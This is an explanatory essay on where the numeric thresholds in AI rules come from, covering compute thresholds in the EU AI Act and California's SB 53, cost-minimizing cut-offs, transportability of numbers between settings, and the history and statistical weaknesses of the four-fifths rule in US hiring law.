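# Where the numeric thresholds in AI rules come from, and whether they transfer

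## What a numeric threshold in a rule does

A numeric threshold is a value of a measured quantity at which a rule attaches a consequence. Voting ages and tax brackets use such thresholds, as do several of the main laws on artificial intelligence. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report to the US government on AI models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). A law-journal article, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, calls this "the first living example of a compute threshold". President Trump revoked the order on taking office, but other governments have set similar thresholds. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets one at 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, uses 10^26. New York has adopted California's figure in its RAISE Act,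 which takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Other numbers in AI rules and proposals don't involve computing power. Auditors of hiring software check whether the share of applicants it selects from one group is at least 80% of the share it selects from another. Buyers ask for 95% accuracy. California's lawmakers defined a catastrophe partly as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and people who want to cap the risk from AI sometimes propose a limit of one chance in a million. Several of these figures come from quite different settings, where people had reasons for choosing them. Whether those reasons also apply to AI depends on each number's original purpose, so it helps to look at the parts of a threshold separately.

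### The parts of a threshold

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, defines a threshold as "a simple decision rule" that compares a quantity with a value and puts whoever exceeds that value under more scrutiny. The rule therefore has three parts: the quantity, the value and the consequence. Underlying them is a fourth, the concern that led lawmakers to write the rule.

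In the limit on lead in toys, one of the working group's own examples, the quantity is the lead content of any part a child can reach, the value is 100 parts per million, the consequence is that the product breaks the law, and the concern is poisoned children. The quantity is closely related to the concern because lead is what does the poisoning. The relationship is less direct in banking. US banks with $250 billion or more in assets count as "systemically important" and face closer supervision from the Federal Reserve. The concern is that one bank's failure will drag down others, and size is only a sign of that risk. The relationship is even less direct for AI models, where lawmakers count training operations because they worry about what a heavily trained model might do, or help someone do.

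Each part can change without changing the others. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which specify thresholds. One, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, would prohibit training above 10^25 operations. Two others would require licensing or monitoring above 10^25 and prohibit training only above 10^27. In EU law, the same 10^25 threshold creates a presumption that a developer can contest. So nobody can judge whether 10^25 is the right number without knowing what crossing it triggers.

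### Triggers, presumptions, limits and targets

A trigger is a threshold that starts further scrutiny or a duty but does not determine whether the activity may go ahead. For example, *California SB 53* (2025) requires a developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys the model, according to the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

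When a threshold creates a rebuttable presumption, crossing it settles the matter unless the regulated party shows otherwise. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51* of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. That presumption puts the model in the class of models with systemic risk, roughly the risk of large-scale harm.

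A limit is a threshold that nobody may cross. A treaty proposal by Scher and colleagues, included in the comparison just mentioned, would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations and require licensing or monitoring from 10^22.

A target is a value that somebody tries to reach, such as 95% accuracy for a program that sorts X-ray images. It becomes a threshold only when a contract or a regulator makes payment or approval depend on reaching it.

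The 10^25 threshold in the European presumption mostly determines who has to make the case about a model's systemic risk. The Commission's text of *Article 52* gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets the condition, or after it becomes known that it will. The developer may attach arguments that "exceptionally" this model poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the classification stands. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on other criteria, such as its number of business users.

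These distinctions matter because a mistake does more harm under a limit than under a trigger. If a harmless model crosses a trigger, its developer loses some time on paperwork and tests. If it crosses a limit, the developer loses the whole project, and the public loses whatever good the model would have done. The same value, measured the same way, can therefore work well enough as a trigger but badly as a limit. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend counting operations on roughly these terms. They want to use the count as a first filter to pick out models for a closer look, and argue that it should generally not determine which safety measures a developer must finally take.

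### Why lawmakers use numbers

Instead of setting numeric thresholds, lawmakers could tell the developers of dangerous models to take reasonable care. Legal theorists call such a command a standard, as opposed to a rule, whose content lawmakers fix in advance. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, and "drive no faster than 55 miles per hour" is a rule.

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared the costs of rules and standards. Rules typically cost more to create, since somebody must work out their content beforehand. Standards cost more to use, because each person has to guess what the standard demands and a court has to decide afterwards. If a rule costs R to write and r each time someone applies it, and a standard costs S to write and s to apply, with R greater than S and s greater than r, the rule is cheaper overall once the number of applications exceeds (R − S)/(s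 − r). For example, a rule that takes an extra $10 million to prepare and saves $10,000 per application pays for itself after a thousand applications. A speed limit soon reaches that number. A law on the most advanced AI models covers few developers, so on cost alone the case for a numeric threshold is weaker than it is for a speed limit.

Kaplow's other consideration, behavior, probably matters more for AI. People are more likely to do what the law requires if they can easily find out what that is. A developer can estimate the size of a training run before starting it, but it may learn whether a court would call its precautions reasonable only after something has gone wrong, which is late if the feared harm is a catastrophe. California's legislature had similar considerations in mind when it told the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions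 in SB 53. The department is to favor definitions that let a developer know early whether the law covers it, that are simple to apply, and that outsiders can verify.

Numeric thresholds misclassify some models because they draw a line at one point, while most risks, as the California working group notes, vary continuously. A model trained with 0.99 × 10^26 operations hardly differs from one trained with 1.01 × 10^26, yet only the larger one brings duties under SB 53. Lowering the threshold covers more harmless models, while raising it misses more of the dangerous ones.

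Some of that error comes from the rule's simplicity, not from fixing its content in advance. Kaplow distinguishes when the law gets its content from how detailed it is, so a rule fixed in advance can still be elaborate. A single number is the simplest kind of rule. The AI Act combines such a rule with a standard. The underlying test is whether the model has high-impact capabilities, judged with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies". The number gives a quick provisional answer, which can then be contested with arguments about the particular model.

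Rule-writers can also borrow a number that someone else has already worked out. This saves effort only if the earlier work answered the same question.

### Compute and FLOP

In writing about AI, "compute" can mean either the hardware or the amount of calculation. Training compute is the total number of operations a computer performs while training a model, which means adjusting the model's internal numbers as it processes data. Most of these are floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are additions and multiplications of numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of these operations per second.

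In Heim and Koessler's worked example, Nvidia's A100, a chip widely used for training, can perform 312 trillion operations per second, so one chip running for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20. Performing 10^25 operations would take about 53,000 chips running for a week, or 1,000 chips running for about a year. Reaching 10^26 would take ten times as many chips or ten times as long. Real chips do not run at full speed throughout, so the actual requirement is higher.

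The total also depends on what is counted, and there is no agreed method, so two laws with the same numeric threshold could cover different models. Researchers' estimates usually cover only the final run of pre-training, the long stage in which a model learns from a large, broad set of data. The Commission's text of *Recital 111*, an explanatory paragraph in the preamble of the EU's AI Act, also includes the generation of artificial training data and fine-tuning, which is later training for particular purposes. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

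### From compute to risk

Training compute is a proxy, which people measure in place of what they care about because it is easier to measure. Several intermediate steps connect the two.

More compute, with more data and a larger model to match, gives lower loss, which is the amount of error in a model's predictions. This relationship is fairly smooth, and researchers call the patterns in it scaling laws. Capability, meaning the practical tasks a model can complete, improves less smoothly as loss falls. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early models in the development of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, though for many purposes a nearly right answer is still wrong. Risk depends on capability but also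 on much outside the model: who can get hold of it, how many people rely on it, how many of them mean harm, and how well society can absorb an attack or a failure. A very capable model that stays in the laboratory may endanger fewer people than a weaker one that anyone can download.

When compute stands in for capability and capability stands in for risk, the errors in the two links compound. If, to use invented figures, compute correlated with capability at 0.8 and capability with risk at 0.8, and the relationships were linear with unrelated errors, compute would correlate with risk at only 0.64. Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capabilities and "an even cruder proxy" for the risk of large-scale harm. In Recital 111, the EU's legislators likewise describe training compute as only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and call for adjusting the threshold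 over time.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compare three kinds of threshold that a regulator or company could set. A compute threshold is easy to apply and can be applied early, but it is the least directly related to harm. A capability threshold, defined by what a model can do, is more directly related, but a model can't be tested against it until the model exists. A risk threshold states how much harm, at what probability, is too much. In principle that is the best basis for a decision, but estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. They recommend using risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions, and keeping compute as the initial filter.

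Researchers disagree about how far rules should rely on training compute. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) reports that some favor compute thresholds if governments implement them well, some reject them as poor proxies, and some would accept them only alongside measures closer to the risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the EU's threshold: that someone can reliably measure or report training compute, that 10^25 meaningfully separates riskier models from safer ones, and that it will continue to do so as the technology changes. The paper disputes all three. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) objects to regulating a proxy as if it were the danger itself, because this misses harmful systems below the threshold and catches large ones that have no path to becoming weapons.

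### Statistical significance

Understanding the numbers that come from hiring law requires the idea of statistical significance. When an employer selects 30% of one group's applicants and 24% of another's, the gap may be due to the selection method or to chance. The difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one at least that large. The usual cut-off for "rarely" is 5%.

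In 20 tosses of a fair coin, a split of 15 to 5 or more lopsided, in either direction, comes up about 4% of the time. That is below the 5% cut-off, so 15 heads counts as significant evidence that the coin is biased. A split of 14 to 6 or more lopsided comes up about 12% of the time, so 14 heads does not. Sample size also matters. Twelve heads in 20 tosses is unremarkable, but 1,200 in 2,000, also 60%, would practically never happen with a fair coin. Significance therefore measures how hard it is to explain a difference by luck, not how large or serious the difference is. The 5% cut-off is itself a threshold, with its own quantity, value, consequence and concern.

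### The numbers and their first settings

| Value | Where it appears in AI rules or proposals | Where it was first used |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (four-fifths) ratio between groups' selection rates | Tests of hiring software | American guidelines on discrimination in hiring |
| 95% accuracy | Performance targets for AI systems | Unclear; the 95% confidence level in statistics is a different quantity |
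| 10^26 operations | California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act | Executive Order 14110 |
| 10^25 operations | EU AI Act | The AI Act itself |
| 45 million monthly users in the EU | A precedent for thresholds based on a model's reach | EU Digital Services Act, for large online platforms and search engines |
| $500 million annual revenue | SB 53, RAISE Act | No earlier source named in SB 53 |
| More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk | No earlier source named in SB 53 |
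| One in a million | A precedent for limits on AI risk | Public-health regulation of cancer risk |
| One in a billion per flight-hour | A precedent for limits on AI risk | Aircraft safety certification |

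## When a number can move from one setting to another

Transfer means using a number chosen for one setting as the threshold in another. For example, a hospital might adopt another hospital's cut-off for ordering a scan, or a legislature might copy a figure from a foreign law. The original justification for the number depended on facts about the first setting, so it applies in the new setting only if those facts hold there too. If they don't, the number may still be a good one, but it needs a new justification.

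### What has to stay the same

A threshold can move to another setting only if the same quantity is measured in the same way in both settings. If that quantity is a proxy, it must also have the same relation to what the rule is concerned with. An exam grade of 80%, for example, indicates more knowledge where examiners mark strictly than where they mark generously.

The number also has to be used for the same purpose in both settings. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes software that predicts which patients in neurological intensive care will die in hospital. In an outside test, nearly 70% of the patients it classed as high risk left the hospital alive. A doctor might accept that error rate in an alert that prompts a second look, but it is far too high for decisions to limit treatment, and the paper warns against using the cut-off that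 way.

The population matters because a score is evidence only about the people or products it describes. The same score usually indicates a lower probability of harm in a population where the harm is rarer.

The harm done by false alarms and by misses also needs to be similar in the two settings. *Predictor characteristics necessary for building a clinically useful risk prediction model* makes this point about preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Doctors can apply a high-risk label more freely when the treatment that follows is harmless than when it has side effects. The paper therefore cautions that its cut-offs may not suit other medical questions.

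Finally, people have to respond to the threshold in the same way once they know where it is. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give the example of a long trial in which cholesterol predicts heart disease. Drug makers then rush to sell products that lower cholesterol, and cholesterol levels may no longer be related to the original treatment in the same way. AI developers could respond less innocently. Koessler and colleagues warn that a limit on estimated risk may give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates.

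How many of these conditions matter depends on how the number was originally justified. A number that somebody chose only because it was easy to remember can be used almost anywhere, while the new setting has to meet many more of the conditions if the number came from a careful study of a particular population.

### The cost-minimizing cut-off

Simple algebra shows how error costs affect a threshold. Suppose an inspector must decide whether to act on a case that has probability p of being harmful. Acting on a harmless case (a false positive) costs C_FP, leaving a harmful case alone (a false negative) costs C_FN, and correct decisions cost nothing.

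If the inspector acts, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP, because the case is harmless with probability 1 − p. If the inspector does nothing, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

This is a special case of the general classification rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), which is to choose the class with the lowest expected cost, given the probabilities.

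If a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off for acting is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the cut-off is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. A case with a 5% chance of harm falls between the two, so the inspector should ignore it in the first setting and act on it in the second, even though the evidence is the same. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, acting on the case has an expected loss of 0.95 in both settings, while ignoring it has an expected loss of 0.45 in the first and 4.95 in the second.

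The formula also works in reverse, so anyone who chooses a probability cut-off has implicitly decided how much worse one kind of error is than the other. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Similarly, *Development and validation of prediction models for diabetic retinopathy*, on an eye disease that diabetes causes, notes that a 10% cut-off treats the harm of a false positive as one-ninth of the benefit of a true positive.

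People can adopt such a ratio without noticing. Classification software commonly uses a default cut-off of 50%, which is right only if the two errors are equally bad. scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a tutorial for a programming library, uses German credit data in which accepting a bad borrower costs five times as much as rejecting a good one. The formula gives a cut-off of one-sixth, or about 17%. For an applicant with a 30% chance of being a bad borrower, approval has an expected cost of 1.5 and refusal 0.7, yet a lender using the default would approve the loan.

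Most thresholds in AI rules apply to something other than a probability, such as a count of operations or a ratio between groups. The threshold that minimizes expected loss is then the value at which the probability of harm reaches C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN), where C_FP and C_FN are the losses from a false positive and a false negative. This threshold transfers to a new setting only if both the ratio of those losses and the relation between the measured quantity and the probability of harm stay the same.

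### The portability trap

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argues that programmers have a habit of ignoring differences between settings. It defines the "portability trap" as the failure to see that a technical solution built for one social context may mislead or do harm in another. Computer scientists learn to admire code that works anywhere. From that point of view, predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, a borrower will default or an applicant will be a bad employee is the same task of sorting cases into two classes.

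The mistakes have very different consequences, though. An employer does a little extra work if résumé-screening software wrongly passes a candidate, but a defendant may stay locked up if a court's software wrongly rates them as dangerous. How people use the output also matters. A developer might promise that certain risk cut-offs will keep racial disparities below a stated level, but Selbst and colleagues point out that judges follow such software inconsistently. If a judge overrides it more often for some kinds of defendant than for others, the disparities may exceed that level.

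Machine-learning researchers can adjust a model to new data with techniques called domain adaptation. Selbst and colleagues think these techniques help only a little, because they treat a change of context as a change in the statistics of inputs and outcomes. But a court and a personnel department also differ in what they consider fair, and two courts may too.

Taken to its limit, this argument would rule out reusing anything. In *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025) argue, more workably, that people who divide up complicated work always leave out some context, and that this causes problems when the missing context mattered. This fits thresholds better, since a number can remain justified in a different setting if its justification never depended on the differences. But neither paper measures how large the error from a careless transfer tends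 to be.

### Measured errors in benefit transfer

Environmental economists have measured how well numbers transfer between settings in their own field. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considers a rule to clean up rivers, its analysts want to know how much people would pay for cleaner water. An original study takes time and money, so they usually take a value from an earlier study of another place, which economists call benefit transfer. In its guidelines, EPA (2024) asks that the two cases be similar in the good being valued, the starting conditions and size of the change, and the affected population. It advises against transfer where the contexts differ greatly, especially for goods with unique attributes, such as a national park.

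The simplest technique is to reuse the value unchanged. In the EPA's example, a study finds that households would pay $20 each for a one-unit improvement on a water quality scale. If a new policy would bring a three-unit improvement to 50,000 households, the analyst multiplies the three figures and gets $3 million. But the $20 was an average for the households studied, whose incomes and local water quality may differ from those of the households the policy would affect.

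In a function transfer, the analyst uses the equation behind the $20 rather than the $20 itself. The equation relates what a household would pay to its income, the existing water quality and the size of the improvement. The analyst applies it to a sample of the new households and averages the results. If the new households are poorer, the answer might be $12 rather than $20. The equation can adjust for different circumstances, but the method still depends on people having similar tastes, so the EPA applies the same similarity requirements to it.

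To test these techniques, researchers conduct an original study at the second site and measure how far the transferred value is from its result. Kaul, Boyle and colleagues (2013), in *What can we learn from benefit transfer errors?*, collected 1,071 such errors from 31 studies and found a median of 39%. Slides on the same research by Kaul and colleagues give a mean error of 172% and a maximum of 7,496%. Without the 146 most extreme cases, the mean falls to 42%. A typical transfer therefore gives a usable rough estimate, but a few are very wrong, and an analyst who has only the transferred value may not know which kind it is.

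Function transfers were generally more accurate than value transfers, which is some evidence for borrowing methods instead of numbers. But the EPA notes that simple value transfers may do better when the two sites are very similar, and that elaborate adjustments don't always improve on a few important ones. *How Reliable are Meta-Analyses for International Benefit Transfers?* found that transfers between countries with similar cultures and institutions could still have large errors, even when the original studies had used similar methods.

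These figures describe dollar values, so they can't be applied to thresholds in AI rules. Economists can also find the error by running a second study, an option rule-makers usually lack. Testing a borrowed threshold in the same way would mean working out the right one for the new setting from scratch, and people often borrow a number to avoid that work.

### Transportability

It would be better to know in advance whether a transfer will succeed. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers list "threats" to generalization but rarely state the assumptions that would permit it, partly because warnings sound prudent and explicit assumptions attract criticism. Their theory of transportability addresses those assumptions for cases in which researchers have run an experiment in one population and want to know the effect in another, where they can only observe.

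In their main example, researchers run a randomized trial in Los Angeles and measure a treatment's effect in each age group. New Yorkers are older on average. If the treatment works equally well in both cities on people of the same age, the researchers can combine the Los Angeles results with New York's age distribution:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

Here P(y | do(x), z) is the probability of outcome y when people of age z receive treatment x, and the asterisk marks New York. Suppose the treatment cures 10% of younger patients and 30% of older ones in both cities. If three-quarters of people in Los Angeles are younger, the overall cure rate there is 15%. If only half of New Yorkers are younger, the overall rate in New York is 20%. The overall rate from Los Angeles would therefore be wrong for New York, even though the age-specific rates transfer.

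Proxies make this harder. Suppose the researchers have no record of age but know each person's language proficiency, which is related to age and has no effect of its own on the treatment or the outcome. They find that proficiency differs between the cities. If this is because New Yorkers are older, the Los Angeles result needs adjusting. If New Yorkers are the same age but learn language skills earlier, the result applies as it stands, and adjusting it would introduce an error. The recorded data fit both explanations, so the researchers need outside knowledge of why the cities differ to choose between them. Training compute presents a similar problem, because a developer that uses fewer operations may be building a weaker model or may have found a more efficient way to train an equally capable one.

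Pearl and Bareinboim handle this by drawing a diagram of causes and effects and marking each mechanism that might differ between the two populations. They assume that any unmarked mechanism works the same way in both. Mathematical rules then determine whether the available data are enough to calculate the effect in the new population. If researchers have to mark every mechanism, the experiment can't help them.

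The method depends on background knowledge that rule-makers may not have, and it covers only part of what goes into a threshold. It could help transfer an estimate of how likely harm is at a given value of the measured quantity. But a threshold also depends on how bad false alarms and misses are, which is partly a value judgment that people in the new setting have to make for themselves.

### Borrowing a number, a method or an authority

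Someone setting a threshold can borrow another institution's number, such as a 10% cut-off, or borrow the formula behind it and put in the new setting's costs, which could give 1%. People can also borrow only a number's authority, by citing the respected body that uses it without showing that that body's reasons apply in the new setting. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins and Chen, 2024) criticizes one example, mortgage-lending software that uses the four-fifths ratio from hiring law.

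Anyone who copies a rounded threshold also copies the rounding, and repetition can make the number look better supported than it is. APACHE II and SOFA, two scoring systems for intensive-care patients, both have a threshold at 3.5 milligrams per deciliter of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* cites this as an example of a memorable round number. Such numbers help doctors act consistently, but the paper argues that they can put patients at extra risk when the best cut-off lies elsewhere.

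A blood-alcohol limit is a harder case because much of it does transfer. Most American states make it an offense to drive a car with a blood-alcohol level of 0.08% or more. Suppose a city wants a limit for people riding electric scooters. The quantity is the same, the police can measure it with the same equipment, and many of the riders also drive.

A drunk driver can easily kill other people, while a drunk scooter rider is mostly a danger to himself, which argues for a higher limit for scooters. But balancing on a scooter may become difficult after fewer drinks than driving does, so there is also a case for a lower limit. The city also has to consider that a strict scooter limit might lead some drinkers to take the car instead.

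To borrow the method, the city would estimate how crash risk rises with blood alcohol among scooter riders, for example by comparing riders who crashed with riders who passed the same places safely. It would then weigh the harm of stopping safe riders against the harm of missing dangerous ones, and account for riders who would switch to cars. The resulting limit could be above or below 0.08%. American pilots may not fly at 0.04% or more. A lower limit makes sense for them because failing to stop one impaired pilot can kill a planeload of passengers, but that reason alone can't determine whether the limit should be 0.04% or 0.02%.

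The city might still reasonably choose 0.08%, because drivers already know the number and a single limit is easier to remember and enforce than two. That justification rests on convenience, not on the evidence about car crashes. If scooter riders turned out to crash often at 0.06%, the city would have to weigh those crashes against the convenience, however well 0.08% worked for cars.

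## The four-fifths rule in American hiring law

The 80% ratio that auditors now apply to hiring software began in the early 1970s as a rule of thumb for state officials in California. An official calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants that the employer chooses, and divides it by the highest rate of any group to get the impact ratio. If an employer hires 50% of the men who apply and 35% of the women, the impact ratio for women is 0.7. That is below 0.8, or four-fifths, so the official looks more closely at how the employer chooses.

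### From California to the federal government

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Many employers at the time gave applicants written tests, which often screened out more black applicants than white ones. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that such a test can break the law even if the employer did not intend to discriminate, unless the test is related to the job. Lawyers call this kind of discrimination disparate impact, or adverse impact. Selection rates nearly always differ a little between groups, so officials had to decide how large a difference deserved their attention.

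California convened a Technical Advisory Committee on Testing in 1971 and issued guidelines the next year. These contain the earliest mention of the four-fifths rule that Watkins and Chen could trace. They found no official written reason for choosing 80%. Their best explanation is an anecdote from Daniel Biddle, a specialist in employment testing, about a meeting of the people who wrote the guidelines.

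According to Biddle, the drafters made two compromises. They wanted a statistical test as the main first step, but they knew that the state's enforcement staff could not carry one out, so they put a ratio test first. Employers that passed would face no further test, so the staff would need statistics only for those that failed. The drafters also disagreed about the ratio, with one camp favoring 70% and the other 90%, and they settled on 80%.

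Federal officials soon adopted the number. A 1974 memo from the Office of Federal Contract Compliance, which policed discrimination by government contractors, made the ratio a trigger for further scrutiny. Other agencies had their own guidance on hiring tests, and employers could not be sure which to follow. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice agreed on the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under section 4(D), the agencies would generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, and would generally not treat a higher ratio as such evidence.

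### What justified the rule

The ratio suited officials because they could calculate it by hand without statistical training, when both training and computers were scarce.

The agencies also had far more cases than they could investigate closely. Watkins and Chen cite a 1978 interview with Eleanor Holmes Norton, then chair of the EEOC, in which the caseload was estimated at up to 80,000 investigations a year. In answers to questions about the Guidelines, the agencies said the ratio was a practical way to keep their attention on "serious discrepancies", not a legal definition. They also ruled out using it to resolve individual complaints.

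An employer that failed the four-fifths test had not automatically broken the law. It could still justify its hiring procedure, usually by "validating" it, and the agencies would treat the procedure as discriminatory only if the employer could not do so. A company that tests typists, for instance, might show that those with higher scores go on to do better work. An employer whose procedure had no adverse impact did not have to validate it. The ratio was a trigger for the agencies' staff, but for an employer that failed, it worked more like a rebuttable presumption, similar in form to the EU's presumption about AI models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

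These are good reasons for having a simple first test, but they don't explain why the ratio should be 80%. A large caseload favors a lower ratio, which flags fewer employers, while the harm from missed discrimination favors a higher one. There is no sign that anybody measured the caseload or the harm before settling on the midpoint between 70% and 90%. Avoiding statistics is also harder to justify now that any office computer can run the tests that California's staff could not.

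### The exceptions

Raghavan and Kim stress in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that the agencies never treated the ratio as final. The Guidelines list exceptions in which a ratio above four-fifths can still indicate adverse impact, and others in which a ratio below it may not.

A ratio above four-fifths may still count as adverse impact if the difference is both statistically and practically significant. Statistical significance alone would flag trivial differences in large applicant pools. If an employer selects 50% of 100,000 men and 49.5% of 100,000 women, chance would produce a gap at least that large only about 2.5% of the time, yet few people would think half a percentage point worth investigating.

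A ratio below four-fifths may not count as adverse impact if it is based on small numbers. If two people apply from one group and the employer hires neither, the ratio is zero, but two applicants are too few to show much about the employer's hiring.

The remaining exceptions concern who applies. An employer known for turning black applicants away may receive applications only from the few who are exceptionally well qualified, which will make its selection rates look more equal than its treatment of applicants is. An employer that recruits widely from a group that seldom applied before may attract many unqualified applicants along with the qualified ones, so its effort to include more people lowers its ratio. The agencies allowed for both situations, which an official can't detect from the ratio.

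### The arithmetic

The ratio depends only on the two selection rates, not on how many people applied. Raghavan and Kim illustrate this with two firms that each hire 30% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants, so both have a ratio of 0.67 and fail the rule. One firm had 100 applicants of each sex and the other had 10. The second firm therefore hired three men and two women, and if it had hired one more woman and one fewer man, it would have failed for discriminating against men.

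Fisher's exact test, which courts sometimes use, shows how much sample size matters. It holds the total number of people hired fixed and calculates how often a random draw from all the applicants would produce a gap between the groups at least as large as the real one. The table applies the test to these selection rates and to a case with a higher ratio.

| Applicants in each group | Hired from each group | Impact ratio | Four-fifths rule | How often chance gives at least this gap |
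|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 and 2 | 0.67 | Fails | 100% |
| 100 | 30 and 20 | 0.67 | Fails | 14% |
| 1,000 | 300 and 200 | 0.67 | Fails | Less than 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 500 and 420 | 0.84 | Passes | 0.04% |

With 10 applicants in each group, the figure is 100% because five jobs can't be split equally between two groups. Even with 100 in each group, the gap is not significant at the usual 5% cut-off. With 1,000, the gap is almost certainly not due to luck.

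The last row shows the opposite problem. An employer that selects 50% of one group and 42% of another passes the four-fifths test, although chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 2,500 times. Had it selected both groups at 50%, it would have chosen 80 more people from the second group.

The result can also depend on whether the official counts the people chosen or the people turned away. If two groups have selection rates of 30% and 20%, the ratio is 0.67, which fails the four-fifths rule. Their rejection rates are 70% and 80%, and dividing the smaller by the larger gives 0.875, which passes. The reverse happens with an easy test. If 90% of one group and 80% of another pass, the ratio of selection rates is 0.89, but the ratio of rejection rates is only 0.5, because people in the second group are twice as likely to be rejected. Fisher's test gives the same result whichever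 outcome the official counts.

The Guidelines compare selection rates rather than rejection rates, so the rule allows a smaller percentage-point gap between groups when an employer selects fewer applicants. If the highest selection rate is 5%, the employer fails the rule once another group's rate drops below 4%, a gap of just over one percentage point. If the highest rate is 90%, the other group's rate has to drop below 72%. A test that at least 80% of every group passes cannot fail the rule, however unequal the rejection rates are.

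### How often the rule is wrong

Statisticians examined the rule soon after the agencies adopted it. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule*, published in *Management Science* in 1979, calculated how often the rule would misclassify employers, for two and three groups across a range of true passing rates. In many situations, the rule flagged a substantial fraction of procedures under which every group had the same chance of passing and missed many under which the chances differed. A companion article, *Another Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule*, gave a way to calculate exact error probabilities when the employer decides beforehand how many people to select.

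An employer that hires by lottery cannot be discriminating, but it can still fail the four-fifths rule by chance. Suppose it draws a quarter of the combined applicants from two groups of equal size. With 10 applicants in each group, it hires five people, and the most even split possible is three and two. The ratio of the two hiring rates is then 0.67, below the threshold of 0.8, so the employer fails every time. With 100 applicants in each group it fails about 41% of the time, and with 1,000 about 0.5%.

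The rule can miss a real difference between groups. Suppose each member of one group has a 30% chance of selection and each member of the other has a 20% chance. With 100 applicants in each group, the employer still passes nearly a quarter of the time, because luck sometimes narrows the gap. More applicants would reduce that error. But if the true chances were 50% and 42%, more applicants would make the employer more likely to pass, because the observed ratio would settle around 0.84, which is above the 0.8 threshold.

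These errors occur when the ratio is used alone. An official who also applied the exceptions would dismiss many of the false alarms from small samples and catch some of the misses in large ones. But the official would then have to test for statistical significance, which the ratio was supposed to make unnecessary.

### In court

Most disparate-impact law developed in lawsuits by workers and civil rights groups. These lawsuits proceed in three steps. The workers first have to show that a particular practice has a disparate impact. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the workers can still win by identifying an alternative that would meet the employer's needs with less discriminatory effect. Statistics matter mostly at the first step, where a four-fifths test could in principle have settled whether a practice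 had a disparate impact.

Judges have mostly declined to let the four-fifths rule decide cases. In the Supreme Court case *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the lead opinion noted that experts had criticized the rule on technical grounds and that it had not provided "more than a rule of thumb for the courts". In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a federal appeals court said the rule might be "a helpful benchmark in certain circumstances" but that courts should not treat it as generally decisive.

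Raghavan and Kim conclude from these and other appeals cases that a ratio below four-fifths is not necessary to show disparate impact, and not always sufficient. Some judges have accepted a low ratio as enough for the first step, while others have refused when few people applied. A ratio above four-fifths has not protected employers when the evidence against them was statistically significant. Courts usually prefer significance tests. Some also ask whether the difference is big enough to matter in practice, and occasionally use the ratio to help answer that.

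Some enforcement agencies also moved away from the rule. Watkins and Chen reported in 2024 that the federal contracting office, whose predecessor wrote the 1974 memo, had dropped it from its compliance manual. They also found that the rule had not spread to other fields along with disparate-impact law. The main fair-lending regulations don't mention it in connection with disparate impact, and a Justice Department manual on discrimination in federally funded programs warns that it does not suit every kind of disparity, even in employment.

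### The rule's standing in 2026

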